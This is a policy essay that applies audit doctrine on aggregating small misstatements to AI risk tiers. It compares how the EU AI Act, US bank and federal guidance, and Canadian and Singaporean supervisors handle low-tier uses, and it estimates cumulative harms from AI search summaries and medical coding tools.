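# When many minor AI uses add up to material risk: what audit doctrine on small errors shows about AI risk tiers

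## What do "low risk" and "material" mean?

Under risk tiering, a law or company policy sorts uses of artificial intelligence (AI) into classes by the harm each could do, and the class determines how much scrutiny a use gets. A hospital's diagnostic tool might be in the top class, and the hospital's meeting-notes assistant in the bottom one, where few or no duties apply. Materiality is the idea that accountants, auditors and courts use to decide which errors in a company's accounts matter. Both ideas allow people to leave small things alone, but auditors also have a doctrine for handling many small errors.

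### Sorting by risk

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance what an organisation will do about the systems in each. An assessor lists the systems, estimates how likely each is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and uses the two estimates to assign it a tier. For example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. The memo is about the most advanced AI systems, but schemes for everyday uses follow much the same steps.

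Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers thought that regulation had become a burden on industry. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists five tasks for the regulator in any such scheme: decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, categorize them, and tie the categories to resources. The European Union's AI Act fits this pattern, banning the uses in its top category and leaving those in its bottom category, "minimal" risk, unregulated.

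The case for sorting by risk is that regulators and compliance teams can't examine everything, so they will set priorities whether or not they admit it. In an interview published as The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, Black recalled a legal-services regulator that studied its own inspection patterns and found that staff spent most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside. A tier scheme at least puts the priorities in writing, where others can challenge them. The obvious alternative, inspecting everyone equally often, would direct most of the effort to low-risk sites and activities, because most of them are low-risk.

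According to The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019), efficient regulation depends on the benefit gained for the cost of regulating, and the level of risk is only part of that. A chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission had recommended treating the agency's work as a portfolio, balanced across low-, medium- and high-risk activities. On this view, even when resources are scarce, a low-risk class can deserve some attention if regulating it costs little and does some good.

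Black and Baldwin (2012) conclude in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". The label reflects how much a risk matters to the organisation assigning it, which may not match how much it matters for the environment or the public. The two researchers worked with the environment regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Regulators who agreed that septic tanks and dry cleaners were low-risk could still disagree about peat harvesting, and even about coal-fired power stations. Money can also influence the labels. Divisions inside an agency talk up their own risks to attract staff, and an agency may recognise only as many "high" risks as it can afford to handle.

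Black and Baldwin distinguish two reasons an activity may be rated low risk: it could not do intolerable harm even without controls, or it could, but someone is managing it well. An AI tool that drafts letters to patients might be in the second group if a nurse reads every letter before it goes out. Its low rating would then depend partly on the nurse's checking. Risks of either kind may stay stable, change, or combine with others into a larger risk.

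Most AI uses sit at the bottom of the scale, at least in British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. Firms rated 62% of their AI uses "low materiality" and 16% high, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary of the results. The survey's "materiality" is a firm's rating of a single use, so it is closer to a risk tier than to materiality in accounting. The figures don't show how much checking the 62% receive.

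### Errors and material errors

A misstatement is an error in a company's accounts, meaning a difference between what the company reported and what the accounting rules require. A company that books a January sale in December has made a misstatement, whether the sale was worth forty dollars or forty million. A misstatement is material if it would probably change or influence the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, defined materiality in roughly these terms in 1980.

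Each FASB standard states that its provisions "need not be applied to immaterial items". An item judged immaterial is therefore exempt, much like an AI use placed in the lowest risk tier.

The legal version of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board, which then approved a sale of TSC's assets to National. The two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board and that a National executive vice president chaired TSC's executive committee.

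The appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought that bar was too low, because managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", and the shareholders would make worse decisions. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. This standard does not require proof that the vote would have changed. In the Court's other phrasing, a missing fact is material if a reasonable investor would see its disclosure as having significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

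The Court's treatment of the facts shows that how much a fact matters depends on what else the reader knows, so nobody can settle materiality by looking at one fact in isolation. The statement already disclosed National's 34% stake and its five directors, so a reader knew that National had influence over TSC. Given that, the two chairmanships were not so obviously important that a judge could declare them material without a trial, and the Court reached the same conclusion whether it took the omissions "separately or together". Had the statement left out the stake and the five directors, it would have been misleading as a matter of law.

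In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from a product should be material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Supreme Court rejected this bright-line rule and repeated the "total mix" test, as the law firm Proskauer reported.

### The case of the 4% overstatement

Accountants also had a bright line. By custom, many companies and auditors treated an error below 5% as immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious, such as senior managers misappropriating company money. In August 1999, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed this custom in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99).

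The bulletin opens with a hypothetical case. While preparing or auditing the year-end accounts, a company's financial managers or its outside auditor find several misstatements. Together these overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents, also 4%. No single item in the accounts is wrong by more than 5%, so management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial and the accounting can stand.

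If two cents is 4%, the company really earned about 50 cents a share. To use invented figures, suppose it has 100 million shares, so its true profit is $50 million and its reported profit is $52 million. If the extra $2 million came from overstating revenue of $500 million, revenue is wrong by 0.4%, which looks negligible, but profit is wrong by 4%. Someone checking line by line can therefore find every line acceptable even though profit, the figure investors care about most, is wrong by a larger percentage.

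The staff said that a company or its auditor may not simply assume that items below a percentage threshold are immaterial. Relying exclusively on any percentage, they wrote, "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They did not object to using 5% as a rule of thumb for a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but calculating the percentage is "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality". The full analysis must consider the size and circumstances of each error, and the combined effect of all the errors.

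The staff found only that nobody can call a 4% overstatement immaterial based on the percentage alone, which leaves open whether it is material. The combined 4% is also under 5%, so the case doesn't show small errors adding up to more than the limit. SAB 99 gives the views of the SEC's staff, which are not rules of the Commission. In a footnote, the staff disclaim definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts, so any lessons for AI are by analogy.

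Still, the staff rejected a recognisable inference, that if no item is over the line, nothing here matters. Suppose a company has 300 AI uses. Its risk team scores each one, finds that 240 fall below the line for closer review, and does not consider those 240 again. Does assigning each AI use to a risk tier separately repeat the reasoning of the managers and the auditor in SAB 99?

In one respect, the AI company may be worse placed than the managers in SAB 99. Those managers had a total for the errors, 4%, and the dispute was over what it meant. The risk team may have no total for the risk from its 240 low-tier uses.

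### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says that a tier scheme misses harm in its lowest class could mean any of these:

- Some low-tier uses are misclassified, and belong in a higher tier on their own account.
- The low-tier uses are harmful in total, even if every one of them is in the right tier.
- Nobody calculates the total.

Black and Baldwin describe a case in which thousands of farmers each let a little effluent into a watercourse, by washing out milking parlours or because fertiliser runs off their fields. Any single small farm presents a very low risk when each site is judged separately, but the widespread practice presents, in their words, "a huge risk" when the activity is judged as a whole.

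A farm would be misclassified if its slurry tank were large enough to poison the river by itself and the regulator had filed the farm as low-risk. An inspector could establish this by visiting that one farm, and the regulator could fix it by moving the farm up a tier. The AI counterpart is a tool that ranks job applicants but that a company has listed as office software. Such errors surely happen, given the pressures on labels that Black and Baldwin describe, but they call for better judgments of individual uses and are no argument against judging uses one at a time.

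The claim that the total is harmful can be true even if every farm deserves its low rating, because the harm depends on how much effluent the river can absorb, and no farm's file contains that figure. Moving farms up a tier would then be an odd response, since no farm is riskier than the regulator thought. To support the claim, someone has to add up the discharges and compare the total with what the river can absorb, because even a long list of wrongly rated farms would not show that the total is harmful.

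The claim that nobody calculates the total is about records and procedures, so one can check it without knowing the state of the river. Nobody may have calculated a total that is harmless, and somebody may have calculated a harmful one and approved it anyway.

The evidence on this last claim is mixed for environmental regulation. When Black and Baldwin surveyed the agencies, respondents thought their own organisations were generally good at noticing changes in risk, but many also said that doing so was very challenging and often happened only after a complaint. Because these officials were assessing their own agencies, the admission probably deserves more weight than the praise. On advanced AI, Caputo and colleagues observe that scholars often focus on how individual companies manage risk, although society accepts the combined risk from all of them, and that the overall level is hard to work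 out.

The most defensible reason for not adding up the harm from low-tier uses is the work involved. An organisation would need a list of those uses and at least a rough estimate of the harm from each, and much of the low tier's purpose is to spare people that work. Black and Baldwin regard this as a core challenge for any risk-based regulator, which has to spend few resources on lower risks but still notice when they have begun to accumulate.

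## How do AI rules decide that a use is minor, and do they ask for a total?

The rules that create AI risk tiers are one place to check whether anyone totals the harm from low-tier uses. Five make a reasonable sample: the European Union's AI Act, the guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026, the White House budget office's memorandum to federal agencies, and the guidelines of the financial supervisors in Canada and Singapore. They differ in what they classify, what makes a use minor, what someone must still write down about it, and whether anyone has to assess minor uses as a group.

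A regulator that tells a bank to consider its models together gives it a duty to aggregate, but without a method for aggregating, the bank could comply by holding a meeting once a year. A method specifies which models to include, what unit to measure them in, how to combine the measurements, and how large a total is too large.

### The EU list of high-risk uses

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check against those laws). Or its provider, the company that puts it on the market, may intend it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice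 and democratic processes.

A system that meets neither description is not high-risk, however many people use it. Its provider and the organisations using it still have a few light duties, such as helping their staff understand AI, but the staff don't have to reach any particular level of knowledge.

Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider assesses the system itself, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

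A company with 300 AI uses may have bought them from 100 providers, each of which classified its own product under Article 6 without knowing what else the company has installed. The company itself doesn't classify them unless it takes on a provider's duties, for example by using a low-tier system for a high-risk purpose.

A test based on intended purpose is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants. Under the Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for nearly anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a paper from a software industry association, objects that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable use, so systems would be classified by capability instead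 of purpose. The draft seems milder than that. The Commission looks at whether the provider's documents limit the system clearly and consistently, although excluding a use in the terms of service won't help a provider whose advertising promotes it.

For products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the test for a safety component. A system that a manufacturer uses solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is unrelated to safety, but if it fails, the appliance could produce carbon monoxide.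 The assessor therefore considers consequences as well as the stated purpose, but only those of one component failing.

### Exemptions for small tasks

A use on the Annex III list can still end up in the low tier. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the provider intends the system for any one of these tasks:

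- a narrow procedural task, such as indexing documents or filing them in predefined folders;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, without reversing it or changing anyone's legal or economic position;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment, provided the system does not itself produce a specific recommendation or evaluation.

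Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants providers to read these exemptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A listed system that profiles people can't use them and is always high-risk. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability. So a tool that files job applications by date might be exempt, while one that files them by the applicant's predicted diligence would not be.

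Adding a human reviewer does not move a listed system to a lower tier either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that high-risk systems need human oversight anyway. The EU scheme therefore mostly avoids the kind of low rating Black and Baldwin describe, which holds only while someone manages the risk well. The exemption for pattern detection is a partial exception because it depends on proper human review.

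None of the four conditions mentions how often a system runs or how many people it affects. Suppose an exempt tool converts job applications into a standard format, and in 1% of cases it drops the applicant's most recent job. An employer that receives 2,000 applications a year would mishandle 20 of them. If employers across Europe put two million applications through the same tool, they would mishandle 20,000. In both cases, the provider could argue equally well that the tool performs a narrow procedural task. A regulator might reply that the larger number amounts to a significant risk of harm, but would have to rely on the general wording of Article 6(3) rather than on the four conditions.

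### What the provider still has to record

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The European Union kept the registration duty in the Omnibus, saying that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But providers no longer have to summarise on the registration form why the system is exempt, or name the member states where they have made it available.

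Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows the entries that remain. The provider enters its contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the exemption it relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. A researcher could use these entries to count the exempted systems by purpose or type of exemption, but not to work out how many employers use each system or how many people it has affected. Since the Omnibus, the entries also no longer show the countries where the provider sells the system.

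This part of the database would include the tool that reformats job applications but not an ordinary meeting-notes assistant, because systems outside the Annex III areas need no entry. The registration rules for exempted systems also do not require an employer to list the low-tier tools it has bought, so the employer may have no inventory from which to calculate a total.

After the Omnibus, the classification rules and high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. High-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one unit is sold before the relevant date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A provider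 could therefore go from one private customer to ten thousand without new duties, as long as it didn't change the design.

### Where the EU looks beyond one system

In a few places, the Act and the Commission's draft treat several minor uses together. Arthur Cox reports that under the draft, several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system whose combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This also applies to agents that coordinate linked actions. In hiring, for example, one tool might extract work histories, another compare them with the job description, and a third draw up the shortlist. The provider could not keep the extraction tool in the low tier by calling it a separate product. According to the law firm Freshfields, a part can stay outside the high-risk tier only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory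 work, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

BSA argues that this could impose high-risk duties on the developer of a harmless component because of what a customer, or a customer's customer, later built with it. BSA has a fair point about who should bear those duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use already becomes its provider, and that company is also better placed to see the parts together. But BSA does not argue that the combined tool is low-risk, so its objection does not weaken the case for assessing the parts together.

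The rule on combined systems covers only parts that contribute to the same decision. In Black and Baldwin's river, it would apply to a farmer who split one large slurry tank into ten small ones to stay under a limit, but not to thousands of farmers who each had one small tank.

Article 7 comes closer to addressing harm that adds up across many small uses. It lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if the use falls in one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. When judging the risk, the Commission must consider how widely people use such systems or are likely to, whether the harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group, and what harm has already occurred. It must also weigh how far people depend on the outcome, how easily someone could correct it, and what benefits the system brings. So if many employers adopted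 the same kind of minor tool and the harm mounted up, the Commission could move the whole category into the high-risk class.

The Commission could not do this for a use outside the eight areas, such as general office work. It would also be judging one type of use at a time, so twenty different minor tools in an employment office, each too harmless to list, would need twenty separate judgments. The Commission also needs evidence on the extent of use, which is one of the criteria. The Act provides for a yearly review of Annex III, but the registration form for exempted systems has no entry for the number of users.

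The clearest requirement for a total applies inside the top tier. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must judge that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are acceptable. Providers of low-tier systems have no such duty, and neither does an organisation that uses a hundred of those systems.

### US banks: exposure and purpose

American bank regulators classify models and tell banks to look at them together. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a supervisory letter known as SR 26-2, introduced the current guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had shaped how banks check their models.

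In the text of the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A credit-scoring model qualifies, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not. The agencies then separate several things that people often run together when they call a model risky:

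- Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its complexity, its assumptions, and the quality and limits of its data.
- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio it affects.
- Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.

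Exposure and purpose together determine whether a model is material. The bank considers inherent risk afterwards, when it judges the overall size of the model risk. A bank can therefore call a complicated model with shaky assumptions immaterial if little depends on it.

For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that might make it material. That is more than an EU provider must do for a system outside the listed uses. A low rating can become outdated as a model's use grows, for example from a small pilot to half the bank's customers, and a bank that follows the guidance should notice the change.

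Watching each model for signs that it is becoming material would not reveal a group that is already material. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank has 60 models it calls immaterial, each estimating losses on a $40 million loan book. If each model underestimates losses by 2% of its loan book, the error is $0.8 million per model, which might be small enough for whoever monitors that model to accept. Across all 60 models, the error is $48 million on loans of $2.4 billion.

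The agencies do provide for this, at least in principle. They say sound practice "involves assessing model risk both individually and in aggregate". They explain that aggregate risk reflects interactions and dependencies among models; shared assumptions, data or methods; and anything else that could affect several models at once. Such a common cause could make all 60 models err in the same direction.

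The guidance leaves the method of aggregate assessment almost entirely to the bank. It contains no formula, limit for the total or timetable. The bank could start with portfolio size, because dollars can be added, but $2.4 billion is the amount exposed to the models, not the amount at risk. Purpose can't be added at all. SR 11-7 included a nearly identical instruction to consider model risk in the aggregate, so the agencies had fifteen years of supervisory experience to draw on and still did not write down a method. Perhaps they thought banks differ too much for a single method, which would be consistent with the rest of the guidance.

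It is also unclear whether immaterial models belong in the aggregate. The sentence on aggregate risk makes no exception for them, but a bank might leave them out by pointing to the passage under which identifying and monitoring immaterial models may be enough. Including them makes more sense, since a shared data error can affect immaterial models as well as material ones. Including them also fits the agencies' description of a model inventory, which they call common industry practice. They say an effective inventory holds enough information to support risk management "at the individual and aggregate levels". A bank that has identified its immaterial models at least knows which ones it could include in the total.

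The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The sentence on aggregation therefore does not impose a duty on banks.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing, and expect a bank's own risk practices to cover them. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. For now, the guidance excludes many tools that a bank would probably rate as minor, such as assistants that summarise meetings or draft routine emails. A bank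 could therefore assess its 60 loan models together, as the agencies recommend, and still have no total that includes its chatbots.

### US federal agencies: high-impact uses

Federal agencies classify uses of AI by their role in decisions. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, and an agency that decides one of its listed uses is not high-impact must document why. The requirements for high-impact uses include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight.

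The words "principal basis" in M-25-21 exclude many of the same uses as the EU's exemptions. If an official decides a benefits claim mainly on a caseworker's report, and an AI tool has only summarised the medical records attached to it, the agency could reasonably conclude that the tool is not high-impact. It could conclude the same about a second tool that translates the claimant's letters and a third that flags missing documents. All three tools would then have shaped the file, though none was a principal basis for the decision. The EU Commission's draft has a rule for combined systems that might cover this case, while M-25-21 leaves the agency to judge each use.

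The agencies do, however, keep the kind of list that a total would need. Each year they publish inventories of their AI uses, including those outside the high-impact class, with exceptions for national security and some other matters. OMB's combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 2,100 uses. Agencies had marked about 350 of them as affecting rights or safety, the categories that an earlier memorandum used before "high-impact" replaced them. About five in six were therefore in the lower class. A reader can count these uses and see which agency runs them, but a tool that ten people use and a tool that ten million people encounter each count as one entry. M-25-21 does not require agencies to combine the lower-class uses into an estimate of harm.

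### Canada and Singapore

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline treats AI and machine-learning methods as models. Under the guideline, institutions should identify and track their models and give each a risk rating based on quantitative factors, such as the size of the portfolio affected, and qualitative ones, such as the model's complexity and autonomy. Models with a low rating receive lighter checks.

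The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate how material the risk of each use is, based on its potential impact, its complexity, and how heavily the institution relies on it. The proposals cover generative AI and AI agents, so a Singaporean bank's inventory would include the chatbots that the American guidance leaves out. Recording reliance is also useful because two uses with the same potential impact deserve different ratings if employees check every output of one and none of the other.

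OSFI's expectations concern model risk across the enterprise, and MAS proposed that boards and senior managers oversee AI risk throughout the firm. A supervisor in either country could fairly expect a board to have some combined picture of that risk, including the minor uses if there were enough of them to matter. But neither document explicitly requires firms to total the risk in the lowest tier. Neither gives a formula for combining the ratings, and ratings such as "low" and "medium" can't simply be added.

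### Duty and method compared

None of the five schemes gives a method for totalling minor uses. SR 26-2 has the most explicit language on aggregation, but a bank may disregard it without criticism. The EU has binding law, but the joint assessment in the Commission's draft covers systems that contribute to one decision, and Article 7 lets the Commission consider the scale of one type of use. OSFI and MAS look at the whole institution but do not specify how to combine its parts. US federal agencies have an inventory but no duty to total the uses in it. Under any of the five schemes, an organisation that wanted a total would have to design the calculation itself, and in the EU it might have to compile the list of uses first.

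| Scheme | What it classifies | What makes a use minor | What someone must still record | Assessment of minor uses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | AI systems, mainly by the purpose the provider intends | It is outside the Annex I and Annex III tests, or qualifies for an Article 6(3) exemption | For exempted systems, a documented assessment and a short public registration; for systems outside the lists, no entry | Only for parts of one larger system, under draft guidelines; no method for a total |
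| US banks, SR 26-2 | Quantitative models, excluding generative and agentic AI | Low exposure and a less important purpose | The model's identity and performance, as recommended practice | Recommended "in aggregate", but not enforceable; no method |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Uses of AI | The output is not a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | An entry in the yearly inventory, with some exceptions | No duty and no method |
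| Canada, OSFI E-23 | Models, including AI | A low risk rating, based on quantities and qualities | Identification and tracking of models | Oversight of model risk across the enterprise; no formula |
| Singapore, MAS proposals of 2025 | Uses of AI, including generative AI and agents | Low impact, complexity and reliance | An inventory entry and a materiality rating | Board oversight of AI risk across the firm; no formula |

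## How can minor AI uses add up to serious harm?

To total the harm from its low-tier AI uses, an organisation has to know how the harms combine. For some uses, it can add them. For others, the sum would be right on average but badly wrong about the worst year, or it would omit harm that arises only between uses. Harm can build up through simple addition, repeated exposure to similar tools, a common cause, interaction between users, and the growth or splitting of a single use.

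### Plain addition

For one use, the expected harm in a year is

H = v × e × h

where *v* is the number of times the tool runs, *e* is the share of runs that go wrong, and *h* is the average harm when one does. Suppose a tool that sorts customer emails sends 1% of them to the wrong department, and each mistake wastes 50 cents of somebody's time. At 10,000 emails a year the harm is $50, and at 200 million it is $1 million. The expected total for several uses is the sum of their *H*s.

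Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results, have a very large *v*. They would probably be in the EU's lowest tier, since general web search is not an Annex III use. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found the summaries accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. One error can do almost no harm. For example, Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986.

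Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced a summary and 9% of the summaries were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour, which fits the Times's phrase "tens of millions". Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives a yearly figure of up to 225 billion. That is 9% of 2.5 trillion, so it seems to be based on only half of searches producing a summary. Both totals are extrapolated from the same test, but they differ by a factor of two over the same period. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes that the hourly figures are hard to pin down.

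The test used 4,326 searches, enough that chance alone would move the 9% error rate by less than one percentage point. Google objected that the benchmark, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA that OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection is stronger, because someone who types in the name of a shop isn't asking that kind of factual question. Oumi also used AI to mark the answers, and the AI can be wrong. But even a 1% error rate on half of all searches would produce nearly three million wrong answers an hour.

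The number of errors is *v* × *e*, but the harm also depends on *h*, which Oumi did not measure. If one in a million of the 225 billion wrong answers costs somebody $1,000, the yearly harm is $225 million. If the proportion is one in a billion, the harm is $225,000, which would be very little for a product of that size.

### Notes that raise the bill

Medical billing has better data on the size of each small effect. An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note, and a coding tool turns notes into the diagnosis and service codes on an insurance claim. A hospital would probably put both in a low risk tier, because they handle paperwork and a clinician or human coder traditionally reviews the result. That review may not last, because *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes newer tools that could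 assign codes on their own.

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California San Francisco's health system who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. Adopters' visits earned 0.04 more relative value units (RVUs) each, the units Medicare uses to price physicians' services. At the Medicare rate the researchers used, that is about $1.30 a visit, with an uncertainty range of roughly 65 cents to $2.30.

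Each adopter gained 1.81 RVUs a week, worth $3,044 a year, so all 698 together would bring in about $2.1 million more annually. Some of this gain comes from extra visits rather than from how physicians describe a visit. Adopters had 0.8 more visits a week, and since an office visit usually earns a few RVUs, those visits could account for most of the $3,044. The $1.30 per visit is therefore the better figure for estimating a billing effect. If scribes were used in 500 million visits a year (an invented number), the effect would be $650 million.

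Other reported gains are larger. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports $1,004 more revenue per provider per month at one health system. Axios' *Future of Health Care* cites a case study in which the scribe Suki brought in up to $1,000 a month per provider. These amounts are about four times what Holmgren and colleagues found, though customers in case studies are unlikely to be typical.

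Insurers have tried to measure the total. They often pay a hospital a fixed amount for an admission, set by the patient's diagnosis group, and pay more if the claim lists complications, so one extra diagnosis can raise the whole payment. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. In hospitals where the diagnosis of anemia from blood loss around childbirth grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, while transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The researchers estimate that this diagnosis code alone added $22 million in spending.

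The $22 million comes from actual claims, so it is closer to a measurement than the Google totals are. The link to AI is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues infer it because the rise coincided with hospitals' adoption of scribes and coding tools, but they also cite studies that found the same upward drift between 2012 and 2019, when people did the coding. The fast-growing hospitals had also started far below the others, which already recorded this anemia in 7.9% of maternity admissions. Part of the rise could be hospitals catching up on a diagnosis they used to leave out, although 12.3% is well above the rate at the other hospitals. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system it had picked for its unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. This is strong evidence of bad coding at that system, but not necessarily at others.

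In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' national federation, published a much larger estimate of $942 million in added costs for its plans from 2023 to 2025, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. Vendors replied that their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had already called insurers' accusations of this kind "unsubstantiated". The insurers' own data chief, Luke Chalker, told CNBC that several factors contribute to more intensive coding and that AI tools are "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The $942 million is therefore better read as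 an upper limit on AI's part of the insurers' estimate. If AI caused a tenth of it, that would still be $94 million.

Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide may be tied to AI-enabled coding, including $1.67 billion for outpatients. That figure is an extrapolation, and the outpatient evidence is hard to interpret. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits they billed at the higher levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 for new ones. But the rules for coding such visits changed in 2021, scribes spread mostly in the last two years of the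 period, and the analysis has no comparison group. Trilliant thinks fuller documentation is a likelier explanation than fraud. Still, it says that a difference of $10 to $40 hardly matters on one visit but could waste millions across all outpatient care.

Extra spending is harmful only where the codes are wrong. If a physician used to forget to record a real complication and the scribe now includes it, the higher bill is correct, and the $1.30 that looked like an error makes up for an earlier omission. GAO concluded in July 2026 that the overall effect on health spending was uncertain. A University of Minnesota team expected to finish the first nationwide study, using Medicare claims, in December 2026, according to McDill (2026).

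### Repeated exposure

Addition treats the tenth error that hits a person as no worse than the first. That is often false. Suppose each of 40 tools at banks, landlords, employers and public offices wrongly refuses 0.5% of the people it assesses, and everybody encounters all 40. If the tools err independently, the chance that a person gets at least one wrongful refusal is

1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

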